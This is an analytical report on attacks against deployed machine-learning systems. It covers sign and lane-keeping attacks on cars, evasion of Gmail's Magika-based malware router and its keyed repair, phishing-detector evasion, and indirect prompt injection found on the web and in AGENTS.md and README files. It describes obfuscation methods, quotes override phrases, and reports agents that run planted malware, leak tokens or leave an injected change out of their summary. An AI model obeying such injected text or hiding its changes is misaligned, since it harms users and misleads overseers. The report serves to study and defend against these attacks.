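One possible reason for the low success rate is that commercial cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues parked each car, placed a sign in view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. Because a one-second clear view is enough for one of these cars to store a sign, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden for almost the whole approach.

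The researchers turned this into a formula. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rate on each stretch. Hiding a real sign requires success on every stretch, so its chance of success is

f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

Making a false sign appear requires success on only one stretch, so its chance is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

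If attacks have a 50% chance of success on each of five stretches, an attack that hides a sign works about 3% of the time, because it must succeed on all five. An attack that creates a false sign works about 97% of the time, because it needs to succeed on only one. A standard evaluation averages over frames, so it would rate both at 50%.

When Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to measurements on six academic detectors, the average transfer success of the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. For the two kinds of attack designed by Zhao's team, the formulas give success rates on these detectors of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one. A false stop sign could make a car brake unexpectedly, but Wang's team did not try false signs on the four cars. The low success rate on those cars therefore applies only to hiding attacks, which memory makes harder.

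Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the cars. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the one that Wang and colleagues fooled had it. The formulas also treat the stretches as independent. A pattern that works at 20 metres may be more likely to work at 15 metres too, in which case hiding a sign is easier than the first formula implies.

### An attack that steers a car out of its lane

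Lane-centring systems steer the car continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. An attacker can affect the car's movement more directly through these systems than through ones that must first recognise an object and then react to it, because a wrong output starts to move the car almost immediately.

A single wrong output still has very little effect, because the software limits how fast the steering can turn. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), from the same research group at the University of California, Irvine, calculate in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that fooling one frame at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. An attacker therefore has to fool many frames in a row, and each small movement changes what the camera sees next. The researchers accounted for this movement when they designed a pattern that looks like dirt on a road repair. The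 pattern was meant to push the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars, and was designed with full knowledge of how it works. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, with the patch added digitally, it succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took less than a second on average. Modelling the car's movement made a large difference. With a 36-metre patch, the full method worked in every scenario, while a comparable attack designed for single frames worked in only half.

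Three further tests brought the attack closer to a real road:

- *Scale model:* the team printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The system tried to steer 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had planned. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions.
- *Simulator:* the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. The patch was 70 metres long.
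- *Real car:* a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten ordinary runs.

In the real car, the researchers fed the attack's effects into the software instead of laying a patch on the road. They tested each step of the attack, but never all the steps together. They also tested only one system, so the result may not carry over to closed commercial ones. Sato and colleagues cite one attack on such a product, in which a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane. That stretch of road had no real lane lines to conflict with the stickers.

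The Camry's other safety features did not prevent any of the collisions. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had fooled. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never saw the automatic emergency brake operate. A backup that relies on the fooled component adds no protection, and a second sensor helps only if the attack doesn't fool it too.

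Sato and colleagues also tried five model-level defences that alter the camera image, such as compressing or blurring it. Against defence settings that preserved normal driving in every scenario, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### Online services and phone apps

An attacker who targets an online image service can upload a file directly, so printing and viewing angles don't matter. The attack may still fail if the service compresses the image, screens it for signs of tampering, or detects an unusual number of queries.

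In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues measured the first two effects on four black-box attacks, including their own, ECLIPSE. All four use the model's confidence scores to guide the search for an adversarial example. The researchers altered photographs of cats until an image classifier labelled them as dogs, then saved them as JPEG files, the usual compressed format for photographs. They counted an example as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. Separately, they trained a detector to recognise altered images from their frequency patterns. In the last column, 0.5 means the detector did no better than guessing and 1 means it separated altered from unaltered images perfectly.

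| Attack | Survived compression | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 |

Ordinary JPEG compression, which was not designed as a defence, weakened more than 80% of the examples from each attack. ECLIPSE does best because it smooths its changes over neighbouring pixels, and compression removes fine detail first.

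The survival figures probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, which leaves almost no margin for later losses. Its examples typically lost 0.15, so an attacker could use more queries to keep searching until the score was high enough to absorb that loss. Panebianco and colleagues used a standard network instead of a commercial service, so the experiment does not show whether a real provider would have noticed the queries.

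An attacker can avoid queries by relying on transfer, but then has to guess what the target is like. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) notes that black-box success rates are almost always lower than white-box ones, perhaps because a white-box attack fits the peculiarities of the model it was built on. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), white-box attacks on one face recognition model mostly succeeded more than 90% of the time. Against two other models, the same faces had widely varying success rates, some as low as 33% and others as high as 94%.

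Attackers can avoid much of this guesswork with some products. Many phone apps run their models on the phone itself, and developers often start from the same public models. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) cites a study of Android apps built with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. More than 87% of the apps were structurally similar, and the researchers' attack succeeded on all ten representative apps they tried.

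## An attack and a repair inside Gmail's malware scanner

Gmail also relied on Magika, a model that anyone could download. Magika identifies a file's type from its contents, and Google released it in early 2024. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used the public copy to get a malicious file through Gmail's malware scanner, then helped repair the weakness. They all worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, and several had helped build Magika. The Gmail team gave them permission in advance to try the attack on the live service, using their own accounts.

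### Why Gmail sorts files before scanning them

Gmail checks an attachment in three stages:

1. A fast signature check looks for obvious features of malware.
2. File-type detectors, one of which is Magika, work out what kind of file it is.
3. A specialised scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs, examines the file in detail.

Sorting the files first, known as routing, saves computation. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues explain in *Magika* (2024) that Gmail's scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, and that specialised scanners can need too much computation to run on all of them. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and takes about six milliseconds on one processor. It is also more accurate than the older tools, which rely on hand-written rules. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that it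 sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office malware scanners that would otherwise have missed them.

Routing also makes the whole scanner depend on the router. Even a perfect PDF scanner can't stop a malicious PDF that Gmail sends to the scanner for Windows programs. The attacker then only has to make Magika, a small network that reads a fraction of the file, misclassify it.

This weakness is older than Magika. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 antivirus scanners with simple, well-known viruses. They changed only the files' metadata, so that a scanner would mistake a file's type or misread its structure while the victim's software still opened it. They found 45 such exploits, which are listed under 2012 in the public register of vulnerabilities, and every scanner was vulnerable to some of them. Three also got past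 Gmail's scanner, although the researchers did not know how it worked. These exploits did not depend on machine learning, so going back to hand-written rules would not have made Gmail's routing safe.

### An attacker with the exact model

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to email malware to a Gmail user. The attacker first creates the malware without thinking about detection, then alters the file until it evades the scanner. The signature check doesn't stop the attacker in this threat model, because a new file won't match anything from an earlier attack.

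The attacker also knows Magika's parameters. This is usually a generous assumption, but here anyone who had downloaded the public model had the parameters, because Gmail used the same ones. The researchers had suspected this, and when they sent several files through Gmail, it behaved in the same way as the public model.

The researchers found adversarial files by adapting a search method designed for attacking language models. The method uses the gradient to pick out the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries replacements and keeps the most damaging one. The researchers measured an attack's difficulty by the number of bytes changed, which makes it possible to compare defences.

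| Target | Condition | Files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magika alone | Any byte may change, even if the file breaks | 1,130 files of 113 types | 5 changed bytes fool it 90% of the time |
| Magika alone | The file must still work | Seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word | 13 changed bytes fool it 90% of the time |
| Gmail's whole scanner | The file must still work and reach the inbox | One malicious PDF | Delivered |

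The 13-byte result is the more realistic of the two for Magika because the altered files still work. Most formats contain space that programs ignore, such as comments, and the researchers made changes only there. The attack worked on all seven formats when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

The test files came from Magika's own test set, which had ten files of each type in the sample, so the 13-byte result seems to be based on about 70 files. When Fratantonio and colleagues built the set, they left out any file from the scanning service VirusTotal that an antivirus program had flagged. The 90% figure therefore applies mostly to harmless files, although the paper's abstract calls them malware. This probably makes little difference, because Magika detects signs of a file's type, and malware has to follow the same formats as other files.

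### From the router to the inbox

Getting a file delivered took more than fooling Magika. Gmail blocks files named as Windows programs, and it appears to send a PDF that keeps its .pdf extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Nasr and colleagues therefore removed the extension from a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and altered the file to mislead older type detectors too. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled.

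The delivery is good evidence that the attack was possible on the live service, but one file is too few to tell how often it would work. Nasr and colleagues also report no result for the same PDF with its extension removed and its bytes unaltered, so it is hard to tell how much the misrouting contributed. Since popular scanners had missed this PDF, Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too.

The victim also has to open a file with no extension. On Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, the altered file opened normally in the PDF viewer. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

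Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a case where an adversarial example is an attacker's best option, because disguising the malicious code from a specialised scanner takes much more work. That is plausible for someone who already has the router's parameters. But the attack on the whole scanner also depended on removing the extension and misleading the rule-based detectors, and neither step requires gradients.

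### Why a private copy was not enough

The obvious repair is for Google to replace the published model with a private copy of Magika trained from a different random start. Attackers would then have to build adversarial examples on another copy and rely on them transferring to Google's. With 10 changed bytes, examples built on one such copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters.

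But the attacker can train more copies too, and search for changes that fool all of them at once. Such changes are more likely to fool a copy that the attacker has never seen. As the number of copies grew, the success rate approached that of an attack on the known model. Four other repairs also had serious weaknesses:

| Repair | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A private model with a different network architecture | Training several different networks made transfer easier again |
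| Reading the bytes from secret positions in the file | Training up to 4,096 copies with varied positions raised success above 90% |
| Adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with a 10-byte budget and below 90% with 15 bytes, and larger changes still worked |
| Training the public model so that its gradients differ from the private one's | Training more copies in the same way made transfer easier again |

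Keeping the positions secret failed because there were too few possible positions. Each segment could move by only a few hundred bytes, so the attacker could train copies on a good sample of the options. The attacker could narrow the options further by sending test files and watching how the target classified them.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The repair that Google deployed has vastly more possible secrets. It borrows part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, and works as follows:

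1. Google chooses a secret key.
2. The software takes 1,536 bytes from the file and cuts them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. One round of AES scrambles each block, by substituting bytes, moving them around and mixing them with one another and with the key.
4. A private model, trained on files scrambled with the same key, identifies the file type from the scrambled blocks.

The key and the private model's parameters are secret. Everything else can be public, and Nasr and colleagues released the code for the defence.

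In an ordinary AES round, changing one byte of a block changes four bytes of the scrambled version, and their new values depend on the key. A copy trained with another key therefore learns different patterns, and a change that misleads it has a largely unrelated effect on Gmail's model. The attacker also cannot train copies for a good sample of the keys, because AES keys have at least 128 bits and so more than 10³⁸ possible values.

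The model can still learn because the software scrambles each 16-byte block separately. The same block always gives the same result, so regular features of a file format remain regular. Accuracy dropped significantly with extra rounds of scrambling, which spread each change more widely. It also dropped when each block's result depended on the previous blocks.

Google therefore uses a single round, which Nasr and colleagues say does not heavily affect accuracy. The round adds less than a microsecond per file. However, even a slight loss of accuracy matters at Gmail's scale. If the scanner handled 100 billion files a week, a fall of 0.1 percentage points would mean about 100 million more misidentified files each week.

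To test the repair, the researchers trained 512 copies of the model with different keys and random starts, then searched for changes that fooled all of them. They had to change 50 bytes to fool the protected model 20% of the time. Training the original Magika took almost seven days on one graphics card, so 512 full runs would take nearly ten years on one card, or a week on 512. An attacker could probably save much of that time, because Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data.

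The result is a large improvement, but 20% is not an upper limit. The researchers estimate that an attacker can free up more than 1,000 bytes near the beginning of most common binary files. They acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more than 50 bytes, and they found that even random changes can fool the protected model if there are enough of them. They also used only 512 copies against the keyed model, compared with 4,096 against secret positions. The much larger number of possible keys is a good reason to expect more copies to help less, but the test with 512 doesn't establish that.

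### Whether a secret is a sound defence

Security engineers distrust systems that are safe only while attackers don't know how they work. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Several earlier defences against adversarial examples apply this principle:

- *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a classifier whose algorithm and training data the attacker knows, but whose key is secret.
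- *The Taboo Trap* (2018) suggests changing the key in response to attacks, and selling versions with different keys so that an attack on one fails on another.
- *Sitatapatra* (2019), by Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, builds keys into the network itself to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

A secret counts as a key only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it, according to *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020). Gmail's key meets the first condition reasonably well. Google would have to retrain the model to replace it, but Fratantonio and colleagues say retraining takes several days and can run automatically.

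It is less certain that nobody can extract the key. The repair uses one round of AES, which is far weaker than the ten or more rounds in the full cipher, so it relies on outsiders never seeing the scrambled bytes. They can still see how Gmail treats the files they send, and Nasr and colleagues don't report trying to work out the key from that.

An attacker may not need the key, because anyone can open a Gmail account, send it altered files and see which ones arrive. Nasr and colleagues found that attacking the protected model directly works better than transferring an attack from another model, and they accept that enough queries could still get past it. *Sitatapatra* has the same limitation, although an example found this way should not work on a system with a different key. But if all Gmail users share one key, a file that gets through once could work against any of them until Google changes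 the key.

Even so, after the repair an attacker can no longer rely on the public parameters to perfect a file in private and send it once. The attacker has to accept a much lower chance of success or experiment on Gmail itself, where Google can look for repeated attempts.

### What publication costs

The difference between the 90% and 35% success rates for 10-byte changes shows roughly how much Google helped attackers by publishing the exact parameters it used. That difference shrinks when the attacker trains more copies, so secrecy without a key offers limited protection. Jana and Shmatikov reached a similar conclusion about conventional scanners. They found dozens of flaws in commercial products without the source code, many with an automated tool, and called secrecy about file processing "a weak defense".

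Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a much smaller disclosure. They asked whether it helps attackers to know that a model has been hardened, and tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers. Attacks usually worked best when the attacker's own model matched the target, hardened or not. For one attack on ImageNet, the target's average error rates were:

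| Attacker's model | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a hardened model, the attacker uses a hardened one too, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender instead secretly uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't push the average above 36.07%. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. It raised the rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points.

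These losses are small, partly because the "transparent" defender in the study must commit to a single model. A defender could publish the odds of using each model (21.5% ordinary, 78.5% hardened) and still hold the attacker to 36.07% by hiding only which one is in use. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with the choice of model as the key. Fenaux and colleagues did not test the effect of publishing a model's parameters, so we can't tell from their figures whether Google should have released Magika.

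Nasr and colleagues defend the release by arguing that it lets researchers study a realistic system and develop better defences. But the researchers here were Google employees, who could have had access without it. Outsiders can't inspect the private model, so the evidence that the repair works comes from the people who designed it.

Google still publishes Magika. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million downloads a month and support for more than 200 file types, but does not mention the attack or the keyed defence. Any system that uses the downloaded parameters to route files to security scanners has the weakness that Gmail had before the repair.

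### A stronger router in the same pipeline

The keyed repair is a model-level defence, meant to make Magika's answer correct under attack. It doesn't fix the underlying weakness in the architecture, which is that one wrong answer can keep a file away from the scanner best suited to it. An attacker who fools the repaired model can therefore still send a file to the wrong scanner.

An architectural repair would make a misclassification less harmful. Gmail already had one such safeguard, a rule that apparently sends files named .pdf to the PDF scanner whatever type Magika assigns. Gmail could extend this by sending each file to every scanner indicated by any of its type detectors. That would require more scanning, and it would not have stopped the PDF in the demonstration if the researchers had fooled all the detectors. Running every scanner on every file would remove the dependence on routing,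 but it would also require the extra scanning that routing is meant to avoid.

Nasr and colleagues aimed only to stop the router from being the weakest part of the scanner. They report that none of their attacks still works on the deployed system. Whether they met that goal also depends on how hard the specialised scanners are to evade, and they did not measure this.

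## What attackers have been observed to do

The researchers who got a file through Gmail's scanner had permission, expert knowledge and the model's parameters. Criminals seldom explain their methods, so anyone studying them has to rely on the traces they leave in security logs, incident reports and public web pages.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a company's website, usually to collect passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to identify logos, look for input forms and compare each page with genuine ones. It then scores how likely the page is to be phishing. If the score is clearly high or low, the product blocks or allows the page automatically. If the detector is uncertain, human analysts check the page.

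In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers kept those connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often, which left 9,174 uncertain cases. Two researchers went through the screenshots one by one until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, roughly 2% of the approximately 4,600 pages they had checked. The rest had confused the detector only because they were unlike its training data, for example when a company had a new logo.

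| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Most tactics make it harder for software to read the company's name, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Some pages may not be deliberate evasions. A blurred or stretched logo could be a careless copy, though carelessness is less likely to explain duplicate forms laid on top of one another.

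Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone used gradients to make these pages, since a phisher who can succeed by cropping a logo doesn't need them. They can't rule it out, because the logs contain the finished pages but no record of how somebody made them. A phisher might find a background pattern by guesswork or by running a search against a substitute model, and the results could look the same. The researchers say they could be certain only by asking the attacker.

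This argument is stronger because the detector is secret. To test a page against the detector, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted. However, the researchers selected the 100 pages by eye, so they could have discarded a page with changes too small to see.

A larger gap comes from sampling only pages with uncertain scores. A phishing page that completely deceived the detector received a low score, and the product let it through without showing it to an analyst. The sample therefore excludes the most successful evasions, whatever method produced them, as well as the failures that the product blocked automatically. Fewer than 5% of the pages analysed that month were in the uncertain group, so the 2% figure can't be used to estimate how many phishing pages are designed to evade detection. The study is good evidence that crude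 changes can lower a commercial detector's confidence, but it can't show how the pages that got through were made.

Competition entrants may explain how they evaded detection, information that logs lack. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, and one person working alone did so in 12 days. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors by querying them. When they saw that the leading team had needed only a few hundred queries, they dropped that plan and relied on their knowledge of HTML, the code that web pages are written in.

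The contest rewarded low query counts, which discouraged automated searches. It also showed entrants the detectors' scores, which phishers normally can't see. Still, the results confirm that people who know how web pages work can evade machine-learning detectors without computing gradients.

### What incident databases contain

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports about AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

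These numbers are low partly because of the search terms. A journalist writing about a scam that got past a filter would probably not use either phrase. An incident also reaches the database only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI system was involved, and makes it public. A company that discovers a way around its own product has reasons not to publicise it.

A specialised catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS would solve the vocabulary problem, but it mixes researchers' exercises with crimes. The 2022 search was also too early to provide evidence about prompt injection against agents.

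### Injected instructions on the public web

Indirect prompt injection is easier for outside researchers to study. The attack is often readable text, and an attacker who wants agents to find it while browsing the web has to publish it. Researchers can then search for it in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion public web pages every month.

Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in April 2026. Its researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of the matching text, and people reviewed the results. They needed these extra steps because most matches from a simple search were harmless, often articles and papers about prompt injection.

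Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions to change the tone of a chatbot's answers. Others promoted a business, specified what AI summaries should include, or tried to keep AI systems away from the site. One site directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number contained instructions to steal data or delete the files on the reader's computer, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

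Google's researchers repeated the search on different versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The smaller rise could easily be due to chance or a change in which pages the archive copied. The figure is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that attacks are becoming common.

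Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the kind of counts missing from Google's report. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Their 3,963 search phrases produced 27,860 matches, of which they confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system. These were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across 285 hosts.

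The researchers then searched for more examples using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This raised the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. The additional instances help show what injections look like, but they came from targeted searches, so only the first 12,075 can be used to estimate how common injections are.

The wording is very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar texts into templates and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instances. The most common, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, about half of those in the study, nearly always once per host. A shared server configuration could produce that pattern, in which case far fewer than 1,018 people decided to use prompt injection.

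In the Common Crawl sample, 80.6% of the instances were in content that the site's own operator had added. A further 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, where an outsider can plant text on somebody else's site. The source matters to the threat because an operator who adds instructions to their own pages may only want to stop AI companies from copying the content, and the stated aims suggest that many do.

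| Aim of the injected text | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system that reads the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The rows overlap because one text can have several aims. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it targets programs that copy web pages in bulk. Asking such a program for random numbers is closer to protest than to theft. However, 157 of the disruptive texts contain more dangerous material, such as a command to delete a database.

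### How often models follow these instructions

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them, each on a different page, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
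| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, with small models following the injection 8.0% of the time. Most of the injections are in parts of the page that people don't see, and the HTML contains signs of this, such as a setting that makes the text invisible. Converting the page to plain text removes those signs, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

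The figures for the last two formats are low partly because some runs failed when the page was too long for the model. Even without the failed runs, the models followed the injection only about 1.4% of the time with HTML and 0.3% with the complete response. In six runs, the model followed the malicious instruction even though it also warned about it.

These percentages describe the mostly crude injections that people have put on web pages so far. Better injections work much more often. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added malicious steps to 500 README files, the documents that explain how to install software. AI agents that followed the altered files sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

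Returning random numbers is not part of summarising a page, so the injection conflicts with the model's task. An agent installing software, however, is supposed to follow the instructions in the README, and a command to upload a configuration file looks like one more step. Fifteen people also reviewed some of the altered files, and none identified the malicious instructions. The README results come entirely from researchers' tests, so they indicate what an attacker could do but are not evidence that anyone has done it.

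### What a keyword search misses

Both web searches began with known phrases, so they could find only attackers who used those phrases or something close to them. A scam page that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first reported in December 2025 illustrates how attackers can avoid a match. Its author had hidden 24 injection attempts in the page and used several methods to disguise the words:

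- invisible characters between the letters
- letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones
- commands split across several parts of the page
- encoded text that a script decodes after the page has loaded
- the same command in several languages

A language model may be able to understand instructions disguised in these ways, but a search for exact English phrases will miss most of them. An attacker can also put an instruction in an image, or configure a server to send it only to AI agents, so that the archive receives a harmless version of the page.

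Attackers may not need any of this. The malicious steps in the README experiment resembled ordinary documentation, so they contained no suspicious phrase to search for. A sample collected by searching for suspicious phrases will miss injections like these, which makes it both too small and skewed towards obvious attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in their collection try to replace the model's task outright, but many of their search phrases were versions of "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly injections of that kind. They describe their count as a lower bound and accept that the number they missed is unknown.

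A public archive also leaves out most social media, pages behind a login, and private emails and documents. An attacker who wants to hijack an email agent would send it an email, which a web search would not find.

The hidden share of injections varies with how the examples are collected. Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of their instances as invisible to an ordinary visitor, while the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, was plain visible text. Khodayari's team counted thousands of injections in the technical headers that a server sends with a page, which no visitor sees and which aren't among Unit 42's main methods. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

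### Scams aimed at AI systems

The page with 24 injections advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text was meant to persuade an AI advertisement checker to approve the page. The page's author had a clear financial motive and took considerable trouble, so this is a much more convincing example of an attempted attack than the pranks in the web archives. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a real advertisement checker.

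In March 2026, Unit 42 described this page and twelve other cases from live websites. They included attempts to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy a pair of running shoes, or recommend a site that impersonated a betting company. Others hardly seem criminal, such as an instruction on a personal blog to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

Unit 42 graded the cases by what would happen if the injection succeeded, because it had little information about which ones did. An instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the cases. The report contains no totals, and its figure for attempts to get past content moderation is 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in a chart. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon. Its cases are evidence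 that people are trying to, but they don't establish that the attempts have succeeded.

Other security companies have found similar pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers a Forcepoint study published in the same month as Google's. The examples in that study were aimed at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler uncovered. One used fake software documentation for a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages, which a prankster would have little reason to do.

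### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

Instructions injected into a web page show what the attacker wanted an agent to do, but a suitable agent may never read them. In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that a real agent had begun to carry out an attacker's instructions.

The attack used an AGENTS.md file, which developers put in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), a malicious version turned up in the Downloads folder of one of Forever Security's customers. It looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a package that carried malware. Forever Security's software stopped the installation.

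Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, suspect that a website put it there, because websites can save files to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything or giving permission. Operating systems ask the user for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

The incident was a real attempt, and it failed. The widely quoted success rates come from tests the researchers ran afterwards. OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed the instructions in the attacker's file in more than 90% of their attempts, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. They ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. For Anthropic's Claude Code, which was harder to deceive, they wrote a different file that redirected the agent's traffic to a server they controlled. This let them capture the user's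 login token, and it worked about half the time.

News reports have blurred this distinction. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the file on the customer's computer also tried to steal session tokens. In Help Net Security's account, only the researchers' own file did.

The conditions for such an attack seem common among the company's customers. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of them start an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. People who buy security software for AI agents probably use agents more than most, so the share among all computer users is likely lower.

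A malicious AGENTS.md can also come from a software library. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated project in which the company's security testers built a malicious library that wrote the file when it detected Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little to the existing risk, because a developer who installs a malicious library is already compromised. That objection is reasonable for the NVIDIA scenario, where the attacker can already run code, but it doesn't apply to the file in the Downloads folder, where the attacker needed the agent to run anything.

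*Weaponizing autonomy*, an article by the security vendor ThreatDown, reports that attackers are also using skills, which are folders of instructions that give an agent a new ability. A skill can include programs as well as text, so a malicious one may work like conventional malware that someone has installed by mistake, without having to deceive the model.

### Instructions from a cloud provider

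An injection can also come from a company the user has chosen to deal with. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes a developer whose AI agent was managing services on Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to return a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text included a request for the computer's login name and internet address, as well as the agent's name, model, current task and instructions.

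The developer had not supplied the text, so he looked for its source. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The text also appeared when he used a different program, but only if the request included the exact identifier of the company's official tool. These checks suggested that the text came from the provider, but he ran them only on his own computer, and another user could not reproduce the result.

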